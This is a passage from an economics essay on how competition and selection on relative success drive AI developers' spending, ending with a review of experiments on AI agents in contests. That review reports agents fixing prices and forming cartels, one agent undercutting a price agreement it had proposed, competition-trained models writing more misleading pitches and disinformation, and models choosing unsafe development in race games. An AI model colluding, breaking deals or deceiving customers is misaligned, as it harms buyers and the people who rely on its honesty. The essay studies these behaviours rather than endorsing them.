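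People make the second comparison when they choose an agent by its record. Suppose a marketplace ranks bidding agents by past profit, and new users choose the top one. If the list contains only two agents that have bid against each other, the one with a preference for winning ranks first. If it contains hundreds, the agents that kept 25 in calmer contests rank first.

Brennan and colleagues also give the example of a customer who hands the next job to the instance that completed the last one. This is an absolute test as long as there is enough work for every successful instance. If two instances compete for a single job, each gains from the other's failure.

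### Funds and chips in fixed supply

Absolute returns become relative when people use them to divide something in fixed supply. Suppose investors have set aside a fixed sum for two developers and divide it in proportion to last year's profits. If both developers want money, each makes 25 and gets half of the sum. If one wants to win instead, it makes only 22.2, but its rival makes 11.1, so it gets two thirds of the sum. The same would happen if the two spent their profits bidding for a fixed supply of chips, or if a platform divided a fixed number of places between their agents.

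The effect depends on how many developers share the fund. If ten developers in five separate markets share it, the one that wants to win gets 9.5% instead of 10%.

For investors, the supply is rarely that closed. They can buy shares in other industries, and they can borrow or raise more money when AI looks profitable, so harming one rival does little to improve a developer's standing among all the investments they could make. A fund that may invest only in leading AI companies is closer to the example, as is a board that pays its chief executive for outperforming one competitor. Ireland observes that firms increasingly judge managers by relative performance, and stresses that this makes the choice of comparison crucial.

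A developer can also gain financially from harming a rival. If the rival loses so much money that it can no longer bid for chips, chips become cheaper for everyone else. A self-interested developer would take this saving into account, so an attempt to exhaust a rival is not by itself evidence of selection on relative success. The saving is part of the prize, as are the existing customers that a loser would forfeit. Whether selection is relative still matters, because self-interested developers who judge their chances correctly would not together spend more than this larger prize on average, whereas developers under relative selection might.

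### Owners who gain from aggressive agents

An owner who cares only about money may still prefer an agent that has other goals. The economist John Vickers showed this in 1984 for firms that hire managers, and Ireland compares Vickers's result with the evolutionary one. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units sold, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 33.3 units and earns a profit of 1,111. If one owner instead rewards its manager as if every unit sold were worth an extra 25, that manager sells 50 units and the other manager cuts back to 25. The first firm's profit rises to 1,250, and the other's falls to 625.

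The other owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the reward that maximizes its own profit, both choose an extra 20 per unit and make 800. Ireland finds that evolution produces even more aggressive managers. If the two firms compare themselves only with each other, the extra reward rises to 50 per unit and both profits fall to zero. If the comparison also includes a second, identical pair of firms, the extra reward is 31.3 per unit and each firm makes 547.

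Aggression doesn't bring the same benefit in a two-sided Tullock contest. An agent that wants to win ends up with a payoff of 22.2 instead of 25, because its rival cuts spending only from 25 to 22.2, too little to offset the cost of the higher bid.

With three contestants, however, an owner can profit from making its agent more aggressive. Suppose the prize is 100, r = 1, and one owner tells its agent to act as if the prize were worth 150. The agent spends 37.5, and the other two do best by cutting their spending from 22.2 to 18.75. The owner's profit rises from 11.1 to 12.5, while each rival's falls to 6.25. If all three owners choose their instructions to maximize their own profit, each tells its agent to act as if the prize were worth 120.

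Boudreau and Shunda (2010), in *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, prove that evolution in a finite population, where selection acts on relative success, favours contestants who overvalue the prize. These contestants spend as much as they would under the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Three contestants who compare themselves only with each other would treat a prize of 100 as if it were worth 150.

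| How agents come to value a prize of 100 | Value they act on | Total spending of three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Owners tell them the truth | 100 | 66.7 |
| Each owner chooses the most profitable instruction | 120 | 80 |
| Selection on relative success | 150 | 100 |

Profit-seeking owners can raise spending above the ordinary Nash equilibrium level by using aggressive agents. But their total spending, like that of other self-interested contestants, would not exceed the value of the prize on average.

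The strategy also works only if rivals know about the aggressive agent and believe that its owner won't restrain it. Once the other two have cut their spending to 18.75, the first owner would earn more by cutting its own from 37.5 to 23.7, and rivals who expect this have no reason to give way. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) argues that firms can make such commitments visible by disclosing which AI systems act for them. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to agents. Macé and colleagues expect other agents to react less than the theory suggests, because they may not know another agent's goals or may already have committed themselves.

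Owners can also use agents to commit themselves to restraint. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when acting through a programmed agent, but also several studies in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. We therefore can't predict from delegation alone whether spending will rise.

### Survival limits

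People may refuse to copy a winner that is losing money, even when they compare rivals with each other. Sano raised this objection to lasting overdissipation. One possible answer is that nobody is losing in relative terms at the ESS, since everyone earns the same. Sano replies that this describes only where the process ends, and that contestants would still have to copy rivals that were losing money to get there.

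Ireland added a survival condition to two models and got very different results. In the first, producers copy a new strategy only if the firm that tries it doesn't make a loss. For example, if the company whose two managers ended up making 45 units each had a fixed cost of 500 per plant, each plant would still make 45 units without the condition and would lose 500. With the condition, each plant stops at 38.5 units, where it breaks even, because a plant that made more would lose money and not be copied, and one that made less would fall behind the other.

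In the all-pay auction, Ireland ruled out only bids that are certain to lose money, meaning those above the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, two contestants compared only with each other then both bid 100. Each wins half the time, so each loses 50 on average, and together they spend 200, the same as without the condition. In a pool of four, a contestant bids 100 half the time and otherwise picks a random amount between 0 and 66.7. Its average bid is 66.7, also the same as without the condition.

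The condition is too weak to affect average spending in the auction. A contestant that loses money almost every time still meets the condition if it has some chance of breaking even. Overdissipation can last if investors in AI companies keep funding any company that could still win, but not if they insist on a profit on average.

Patient investors may also have good reasons to accept losses. Sano mentions earlier work with the economist Jun-ichi Itaya on repeated contests in which contestants decide each round whether to stay. Their total spending can exceed the prize in every round they fight, but their expected profit over the whole contest is zero. Presumably they accept losses now because rivals may drop out and leave them the later prizes. Several years of losses at an AI company therefore don't show that its investors are copying a losing strategy.

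A developer that must fund itself from its own capital faces a stricter limit than one with such investors. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%. A lineage whose copies all choose the first action dies out as soon as the environment rewards the second. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the first action and 20% choose the second.

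The same reasoning applies to capital in a lottery contest. Suppose two developers each have 100 and each spend 50, the ESS level, to compete for a prize of 100. Each breaks even on average, but the winner ends up with 150 and the loser with 50. If spending and the prize stay in proportion to capital, a developer that wins once and loses once has 75 left. If both had spent at the Nash level of 25, it would have 131. A developer spending at the ESS level would therefore tend to run out of money unless somebody kept adding more.

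People may also stop copying once they have seen the results. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a 1,200-period experiment in which producers could see everyone's output and profit but didn't know how output determined profit. Within 50 periods output reached highly competitive levels, as the theory of copying predicts. By period 100 it had started to fall, and eventually the players produced so little that they were effectively colluding. A company that sets its budget once a year would need a century to reach the start of that decline, but AI agents could play all 1,200 periods in a day.

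## What changes when spending makes the prize grow

In the examples so far, the prize was worth the same however much the contestants spent, but AI spending often makes the prize grow. Developers spend money on better models, which attract customers who wouldn't have paid for the old ones, and some of the research also helps other companies. Someone who expects AI competition to be productive could therefore object that the theory treats creating wealth as fighting over it.

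A growing prize doesn't stop contestants from competing away their profits. But it can make those lost profits a good deal for everyone else.

### A prize that depends on total spending

*Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) studies Tullock contests where everyone's effort adds to the prize. The example below is one of Chung's with every amount multiplied by 25. Chung considers only self-interested contestants, so the results for selection on relative success are a new application of Schaffer's test, not a published theorem.

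Let X be the total spending of all contestants, and let the prize be V(X) = 10√X. If they spend 25 in total, the prize is 50. If they spend 100, it is 100. Each extra dollar enlarges the prize, but by less than the one before. The contestants divide the prize in proportion to their spending, so each dollar spent brings back V/X dollars, and contestant i's payoff is x_i(V/X − 1). Its lead over contestant j is

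(x_i − x_j)(V/X − 1)

As with a fixed prize, the bigger spender is ahead while total spending is below the prize and behind once total spending is above it. If the contestants compare themselves only with each other, total spending therefore stops rising at 100, where it equals the prize (V = X).

| | Total spending | Prize | Left for the contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the contestants jointly | 25 | 50 | 25 |
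| Nash equilibrium, three contestants | 69.4 | 83.3 | 13.9 |
| Selection on relative success | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Chung proves that with r = 1, self-interested contestants always spend more than is best for them jointly. Suppose three contestants split a total of $25 equally, and this total is best for them jointly. If one of them adds a dollar, the prize grows by about a dollar, so the amount left after spending hardly changes. But that contestant's share of the amount left rises from 33.3% to 35.9%, so each contestant has a reason to add a dollar.

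Selection on relative success pushes spending above the Nash equilibrium, where each of the three contestants spends 23.1 and keeps 4.6. If one of them spends 10 more, the prize grows from 83.3 to 89.1, but that contestant keeps only 4.0 and its rivals keep 2.8 each. All three are worse off, but the others copy the bigger spender because it keeps more than they do.

### When an extra dollar helps rivals

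A contestant that spends more takes part of its rivals' share of the prize, but it also makes the prize larger. The contest's decisiveness, r, determines which effect is larger. If r is low, rivals lose so little of their share that they gain overall.

At the ESS, total spending is still r times the prize, as in the basic theorem. The prize's growth doesn't change this because contestants that spend equal amounts get equal shares of it, so none gets ahead. In the example, X = r × 10√X, so total spending is 100r². For three contestants, the results are as follows.

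| r | Nash total | Left for contestants | ESS total | Left for contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 69.4 | 13.9 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 93.4 | 3.2 | 144 | −24 |

Chung shows that self-interested contestants spend less than would be best for them jointly when r is below a threshold (0.5 in this example). Below that threshold, selection on relative success lowers spending further, because a contestant that spends more helps its rivals more than itself, so others don't copy it. With a fixed prize, by contrast, selection on relative success could only raise spending above the Nash level.

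The same logic applies to what contestants spend money on. Suppose one of two developers can fund either a research project or an advertising campaign for the same price. The research would earn it 10, and its rival would earn 8 by using the results. The campaign would earn it 5 and cost the rival 5. A self-interested developer would choose the research. But the campaign would put it 10 ahead instead of 2, so selection on relative success favours the campaign. It also favours keeping research secret, even when publishing would cost the developer nothing.

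### The same contest as a market

Fallucchi and colleagues point out in a footnote that a share contest has the same payoffs as a market in which producers decide how much to make. Each dollar of spending corresponds to one unit of output that costs a dollar to produce, and the price is V/X.

Suppose two producers compete for a fixed prize of 100, meaning buyers spend 100 in total whatever the price, and each unit costs 1 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, the producers make 50 units and sell them at 2 each. Under selection on relative success, they make 100 units and sell them at 1 each. Their joint profit falls from 50 to zero, but buyers get twice as many units for the same money. If the producers had instead spent the extra 50 on advertisements that only moved customers from one to the other, their profits would have been the same, but the whole 50 would have been wasted. We therefore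 can't tell from low profits whether competition was wasteful.

With the growing prize, the price is 2 when total spending is best for the contestants jointly, which is what a monopolist would charge. It is 1.20 at the Nash equilibrium with three producers, and 1 at the ESS. Ireland gives a general formula for producers under selection on relative success. The mark-up, meaning the part of the price that exceeds the cost of making another unit, is

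(p − c)/p = (N − n)/(n(N − 1)ε)

where p is the price, c is the cost of one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the example, ε is 2. If all the producers compare themselves only with each other, N equals n and the mark-up is zero. If three producers also compare themselves with three in a second, identical market, N is 6 and the mark-up is 10%. Each market then makes 81 units, sells them at 1.11 and earns a total profit of 9.

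Selection on relative success can push the price down to cost, as with the two plants in Schaffer's paradox, and economists usually want competition to do this. But if an AI developer's price covered only the cost of answering one more question, it would not cover the cost of training. Under Ireland's survival condition, the price would instead stop falling where it covers all costs, as it did for the plants with a fixed cost. Ireland compares this to a market where the threat of new entrants keeps profits at zero, although here the result doesn't depend on there being any potential entrants.

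### How much spending is best for everyone?

Buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they actually pay. In the market with the growing prize, this gain always equals the producers' revenue V. More generally, suppose users receive a benefit of k times V that developers can't charge for. The total gain to developers and users is then (1 + k)V − X, which is largest when total spending X is 25(1 + k)².

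| k | Best total spending | Total gain if they spend 25 | If they spend 69.4 | If they spend 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 13.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56.3 | 50 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 97.2 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 175 | 263.9 | 300 |

At k = 1, selection on relative success leads developers to spend exactly the right amount for society, although they earn nothing. At any higher k, they spend too little even under this selection. Three self-interested developers do better for society than developers under selection on relative success only if k is below about 0.83.

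In a more detailed model, competing firms can also invest too little in AI. In a numerical example from *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), people are better off when firms in one sector jointly expand their AI capacity slightly beyond the level they would choose in competition. This held in 25 of 27 versions with different assumptions.

Harm to outsiders can offset the benefit to users. If k is 1 but each dollar of spending causes an expected dollar of harm, for instance by adding to the shared risk in Gan's model of an AI race, the best total falls from 100 back to 25.

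The formula assumes that users' benefit keeps growing in step with the prize. If it doesn't, their total benefit is a poor guide to whether developers should spend more. When total spending is 100, another dollar adds 50 cents to the prize, so it is worth spending only if it also brings users at least 50 cents. Suppose users gain 1,000 from having AI, but nothing from any spending beyond the first 25. If developers spend 100, users' benefit is ten times the prize, but the last 75 of spending added only 50 to the prize and nothing for users, so society would have been better off without that 75.

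Chung's assumption that everyone's effort enlarges the prize is too favorable when developers duplicate each other's work. If three developers each spend 33.3 in secret and make the same discoveries, the prize is only the 57.7 that one of them could have created alone. With k = 1, the total gain is then about 15 instead of 100.

### Sorting AI spending

One way to judge a kind of spending is to imagine that all developers cut it in half at the same time. If users would end up with worse or fewer products, the spending was adding value. If products and market shares would stay about the same, it was mostly moving value between developers. The classification below applies this test by judgement, not measurement.

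| Spending | What it can add | What it can merely move |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that answer users' requests | More and faster answers | Customers, if rivals have capacity to spare |
| New research | Better models, and knowledge that others can use | A temporary lead |
| Repeating a rival's secret research | A second supplier and lower prices | The rival's customers |
| Selling below cost | More use by people who couldn't afford it | Money from investors to users |
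| Bidding for scarce researchers | Knowledge that they bring with them | Researchers, and money to pay them |
| Advertising and tuning models for leaderboards | Some information for buyers | Customers |
| Higher bids by agents for a fixed resource | A better match between resource and user | The resource |

Most kinds of spending do some of both. Chung mentions that when the US government regulated air fares and routes, airlines competed for passengers by offering lavish service. Passengers enjoyed the service, so it wasn't pure waste, but many of them might have preferred a cheaper ticket. A slightly better AI model can likewise be a real improvement that is worth less to users than it cost to build.

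Pay for researchers is hard to classify. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. If a researcher would do the same work at either company, most of that money moves from shareholders to the researcher, and society loses little.

But researchers who change jobs also spread what they know. Wang and colleagues used more than 460 million job records to track AI workers moving among over 16,000 US companies between 2010 and 2023. Companies benefited from the AI investments of the firms they hired from, and the effect on productivity was two to three times as large as for ordinary information technology. The benefit came mainly from hiring people who had worked at firms that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. A bidding war for such people can therefore make the industry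 more productive even when each company only wants to weaken a rival.

Companies don't sort spending this way in their accounts. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the share of revenue that its cloud partners keep as a sales and marketing cost, so that line covers much more than advertising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for the first half of 2026, but we can't tell from a single total like this how much spending was wasteful.

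### Does research help rivals or hurt them?

A firm's research gives other firms knowledge they can use, but it also takes customers from them, which is called business stealing. Economists have tried to measure both effects. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, note that if business stealing were the larger effect, firms might do too much research, as in an arms race.

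The two effects are hard to separate because a firm's rivals often use similar technology. Lucking and colleagues measured how similar US firms' technology was, using the kinds of patents they held, and how directly the firms competed, using the industries they sold in. A firm should gain when others with similar patents do more research, and lose when others that sell similar products do. Using data that ran to 2015 for most measures, they found large gains from shared technology and smaller losses from rivalry. They estimated that an extra dollar of research had a return of 58% for society and 14% for the firm that spent it.

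*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, which introduced this method, found social returns at least twice as high as private ones. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of recent work, also concludes that social returns are well above private ones. However, firms pay for some of the knowledge they get from other firms. When Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) added data on technology that firms sold or licensed to each other, in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, the gap between social and private returns narrowed.

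These results make it harder to argue that competition in research is mostly waste. But they are averages over many industries, and the leading AI developers are unusually close to each other in both technology and products. One developer's discovery can therefore help a rival's engineers and also draw away the rival's customers. Patents also have to describe the invention, whereas an AI developer can keep a training method secret until an employee leaves or someone else works it out.

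Selection on relative success can still operate when research has high social returns. If a developer's research mainly benefits firms it isn't compared with, such as drug companies or software firms, the research doesn't put the developer at a disadvantage. Its direct rivals may still lose overall, in which case selection pushes its spending up. If its rivals are the main beneficiaries, as when r is 0.25 in the example, selection pushes its spending down, even though society would gain from more research.

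### What users gain from AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much users gain from AI by asking representative samples of Americans whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the average user needed an estimated $124.50 to do so. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this comes to about $172 billion a year.

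The same study estimates worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025, so American users alone gained roughly 12 times as much as the companies took in from consumers. An earlier comparison by two of the same economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), used US figures for both gain and revenue and found a gain of $97 billion in 2024 and revenue of about $7 billion, a ratio of about 14. Such ratios aren't unusual for new technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3% of the total returns from major advances in the second half of the twentieth century, which would make k about 32.

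If k were really 12, the best total spending in the example would be 4,225, more than 40 times the ESS level. But the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, while the best level of spending depends on how much users gain from the latest improvement. People who used several tools didn't value access significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean that the tools are close substitutes. A developer that spends heavily to win a user from a close substitute adds little value for that user.

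Individual values also varied widely around the average. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation ignores any value above $500, so it may understate the total. But nobody in the survey had to give up AI, and people don't always do what they say they would. The estimate also leaves out harms to others and most of what businesses gain, although businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

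More recent figures from the same research group are weak evidence of how much further improvements are worth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimates, puts the annual gain at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Until March, most of the growth came from users valuing the tools more. Between March and July it came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. So total benefits can rise even when the average user doesn't benefit more, though four months of survey data can't show that improvements have stopped mattering to users, and new users may simply value AI less than the early ones did.

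## How AI agents behave in contests

The theory predicts how much contestants will spend after copying one another many times. Experiments with AI agents mostly show how agents behave before anyone has selected them for success. This initial behavior determines whether selection would have to raise or lower their spending to reach the predicted level.

### Bidding for shares of a resource

Yao and colleagues used agents running on Google's Gemini Pro model in their bidding game, a share contest with r = 1. Each agent worked in a separate session and couldn't see the others' reasoning. When the agents were told to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore later ones, their bids settled at the Nash level, which is 0.5 each for two agents and a prize of 2.

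In another version, the agents were told to seek the highest total profit over ten rounds. They were also told that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, each would keep its share at a lower cost, and were advised to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. Bids then fell far below the Nash level. At one point, one agent bid 0.1 and the other 0.2. Scaled to a prize of 100, those bids are 5 and 10, a total of 15, compared with 50 at the Nash equilibrium and 100 at the ESS.

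The agent that had bid 0.1 did so again, reasoning that its profit had risen from 0.50 to about 0.57 and that both agents would earn 0.90 if its rival also lowered its bid to 0.1. The rival was earning about 1.13, twice as much, so anyone selecting on relative success would have copied the rival.

Fairness was central to the agents' reasoning. Yao and colleagues model each agent as adding its rivals' payoffs to its own, with a weight that changes each round. In a two-agent market game, they estimate that this weight rose from 0 to 1 within five rounds, as the agents cut their output from 5 units each to the 3.75 that maximises their joint profit. Selection on relative success in a pool of two would instead produce a weight of −1 and an output of 7.5 units each.

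The restraint had limits. When the experimenters made one agent's rival produce more, the agent raised its own output, then lowered it again after the rival cut back. In the last round, when restraint could no longer increase later profits, the agent chose the most profitable output.

The instructions had also described the benefits of low bids, so the bidding game shows that agents can follow a plan for restraint, not that they would think of one. Agents told only to maximise their profit over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In groups of more than two, agents that saw only the total of everyone's actions behaved erratically, although that total is enough for a contestant to calculate its best response. The Nottingham students, who could work out the same total, reached the Nash level.

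AI agents don't always share people's tendency to bid too much. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, but people usually bid more. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid less, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the right amount, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much.

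These auctions aren't contests, because losers pay nothing. But if agents also start with low spending in contests, selection on relative success would have to raise it to reach the ESS, whereas it lowered spending among the students Duffy and colleagues studied.

### Racing under risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited about 340 people online to play companies racing in pairs. Each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

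A player that chose Unsafe and won might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. For a player that always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player that chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

This isn't quite a contest in the sense used so far, because a loser gives up nothing for the risks it took. But doing better than the other players is still different from doing well in absolute terms. The table shows the average earnings of players that make the same choice in every round.

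| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, a player facing a Safe rival loses points by switching to Unsafe, but its rival loses more, which is spite in Schaffer's sense. If each player's score were compared only with its rival's, selection would favour Unsafe over Safe even at 90%, although both players would then get 6.8 points instead of 59.

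People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's willingness to take gambles, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

In the full statistical model, if a player was level with its rival and had just chosen Safe, its odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80% higher when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered its odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%.

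The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the title suggests. The effect of being ahead is not statistically significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices, and it disappears for players who have just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who fell behind, so they can't be sure that position caused the choices.

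They also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. If strategy A earns f_A and strategy B earns f_B, a player using B switches to A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where β measures how strongly copying depends on success. With β = 2, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. People's behaviour didn't change nearly so sharply, and the model fits them best with β = 0.01. A player then switches to a strategy that earns 10 points more only 52.5% of the time, hardly more often than by tossing a coin. The good fit is therefore poor evidence that people were copying success.

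Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same race against copies of themselves.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models' play was much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar games and found eleven common patterns of play. People's games included all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, as a self-interested player would against a Safe rival.

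The models also differed in how they responded to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. But when the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because players that choose Unsafe more often are more likely to take the lead. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position.

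Changing the described attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The number of rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

Some of these choices may reflect confusion about the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the table may well do better, but their choices alone don't show that they understood the game.

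If agents built on the same model play almost identically, most of the variation available for selection is between models and between sets of instructions. A market with thousands of agents might then contain only a few strategies. When whole models compete and people copy or abandon each one as a unit, the pool of competitors is small, and the theory predicts the most overspending in small pools.

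### Competing for customers

Of these studies, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to selecting AI models by competitive success. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of competing sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch most of them preferred and discarded the other. They did the same with election messages and social media posts.

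Training made Llama's pitches more persuasive. After one version of the training, simulated customers and real people both preferred them to the untrained model's pitches about 56% of the time. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered both models, two training methods and five kinds of such content.

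These results suggest that competing for an audience can make models less honest, but they don't show whether relative selection is the cause. The model faced no penalty for writing a more persuasive pitch, so one pitch could gain only what the other lost, which made relative and absolute success the same. Penalizing the model for the computing time behind each pitch would separate the two.

Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, has a benchmark in which agents pay to compete. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances for both versions.

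| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models made less money when they competed, but the drop doesn't measure waste. Sharing a location also meant sharing customers, and any money lost through lower prices stayed with those customers.

A developer would keep Grok after testing each model alone, but Opus after testing them in the Arena. This reversal may be chance, since the two models were only $164 apart over four Arena games, but it shows how the choice of test could decide which model a developer keeps.

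In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, after spending only $65 per business on advertising and making no sales.

When everyone is losing money, the smallest spender often comes first, as it does in a share contest once total spending exceeds the prize. But the businesses sold different things, so higher spending by one hardly harmed the others. They also had only 77 hours to earn back their startup costs.

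### Agents that collude

Agents can also agree to compete less, and would then spend less than the Nash amount. The market equivalent is price-fixing, since sellers that keep prices high sell fewer units.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions in which AI agents played three buyers and three sellers. Their instructions were to maximise their profit over eight rounds. The agents could message each other, but the instructions did not suggest using messages to fix prices. The model o3, which was also one of the 13 models tested, scored each game for illegal cooperation from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns to win. The paper reports no human check of o3's scores.

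Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 didn't collude in their Arena games, so competing agents don't always collude.

Agents also break agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to win its rivals' customers.

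High prices don't prove that agents are colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) describes a market with 11 buyers, 11 sellers and a competitive price of $2.00. The agents could see past offers and trades but could not send messages. In the fifth and last round, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents traded at an average of $2.24. Their market achieved only 72% of the possible gains from trade, and the market with GPT-5.4 agents achieved 67%. Many GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and never closed a deal.

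Whether selection would break up a cartel depends on the size of the pool. Suppose pairs of agents play ten rounds of a share contest for a prize of 100 per round, with r = 1. One kind of agent, a matcher, bids 5 in the first round and then copies its rival's previous bid. Two matchers playing each other earn 450 each. An agent that always bids 50 earns 40.9 against a matcher, all of it in the first round, while the matcher earns 4.1.

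In a pool of two, the high bidder finishes ahead and its strategy spreads. But suppose a pool of four has one high bidder and three matchers, and the players are paired at random. The matchers then earn about 301 on average, far more than the high bidder. Restraint could therefore survive selection in a pool of four, even though the basic theory predicts spending above the Nash level at that size.

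This protection is weaker when agents know which round is last. An agent that acts as a matcher for nine rounds and then bids 17 in the last earns about 465, while the other three average 441. Once that strategy has spread, raising the bid one round earlier becomes profitable, and restraint can break down round by round, starting from the last. Agents that don't know when the contest will end are therefore more likely to keep a cartel going.

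### Speed races between trading programs

Trading programs have competed in real markets for much longer than AI agents have. When news makes a quoted share price out of date, several programs rush to trade at the old price, and usually only the first to reach the exchange succeeds. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts, so they could see the losers as well as the winners.

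Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in each large British company's shares. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that trading would be 17% cheaper without races, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

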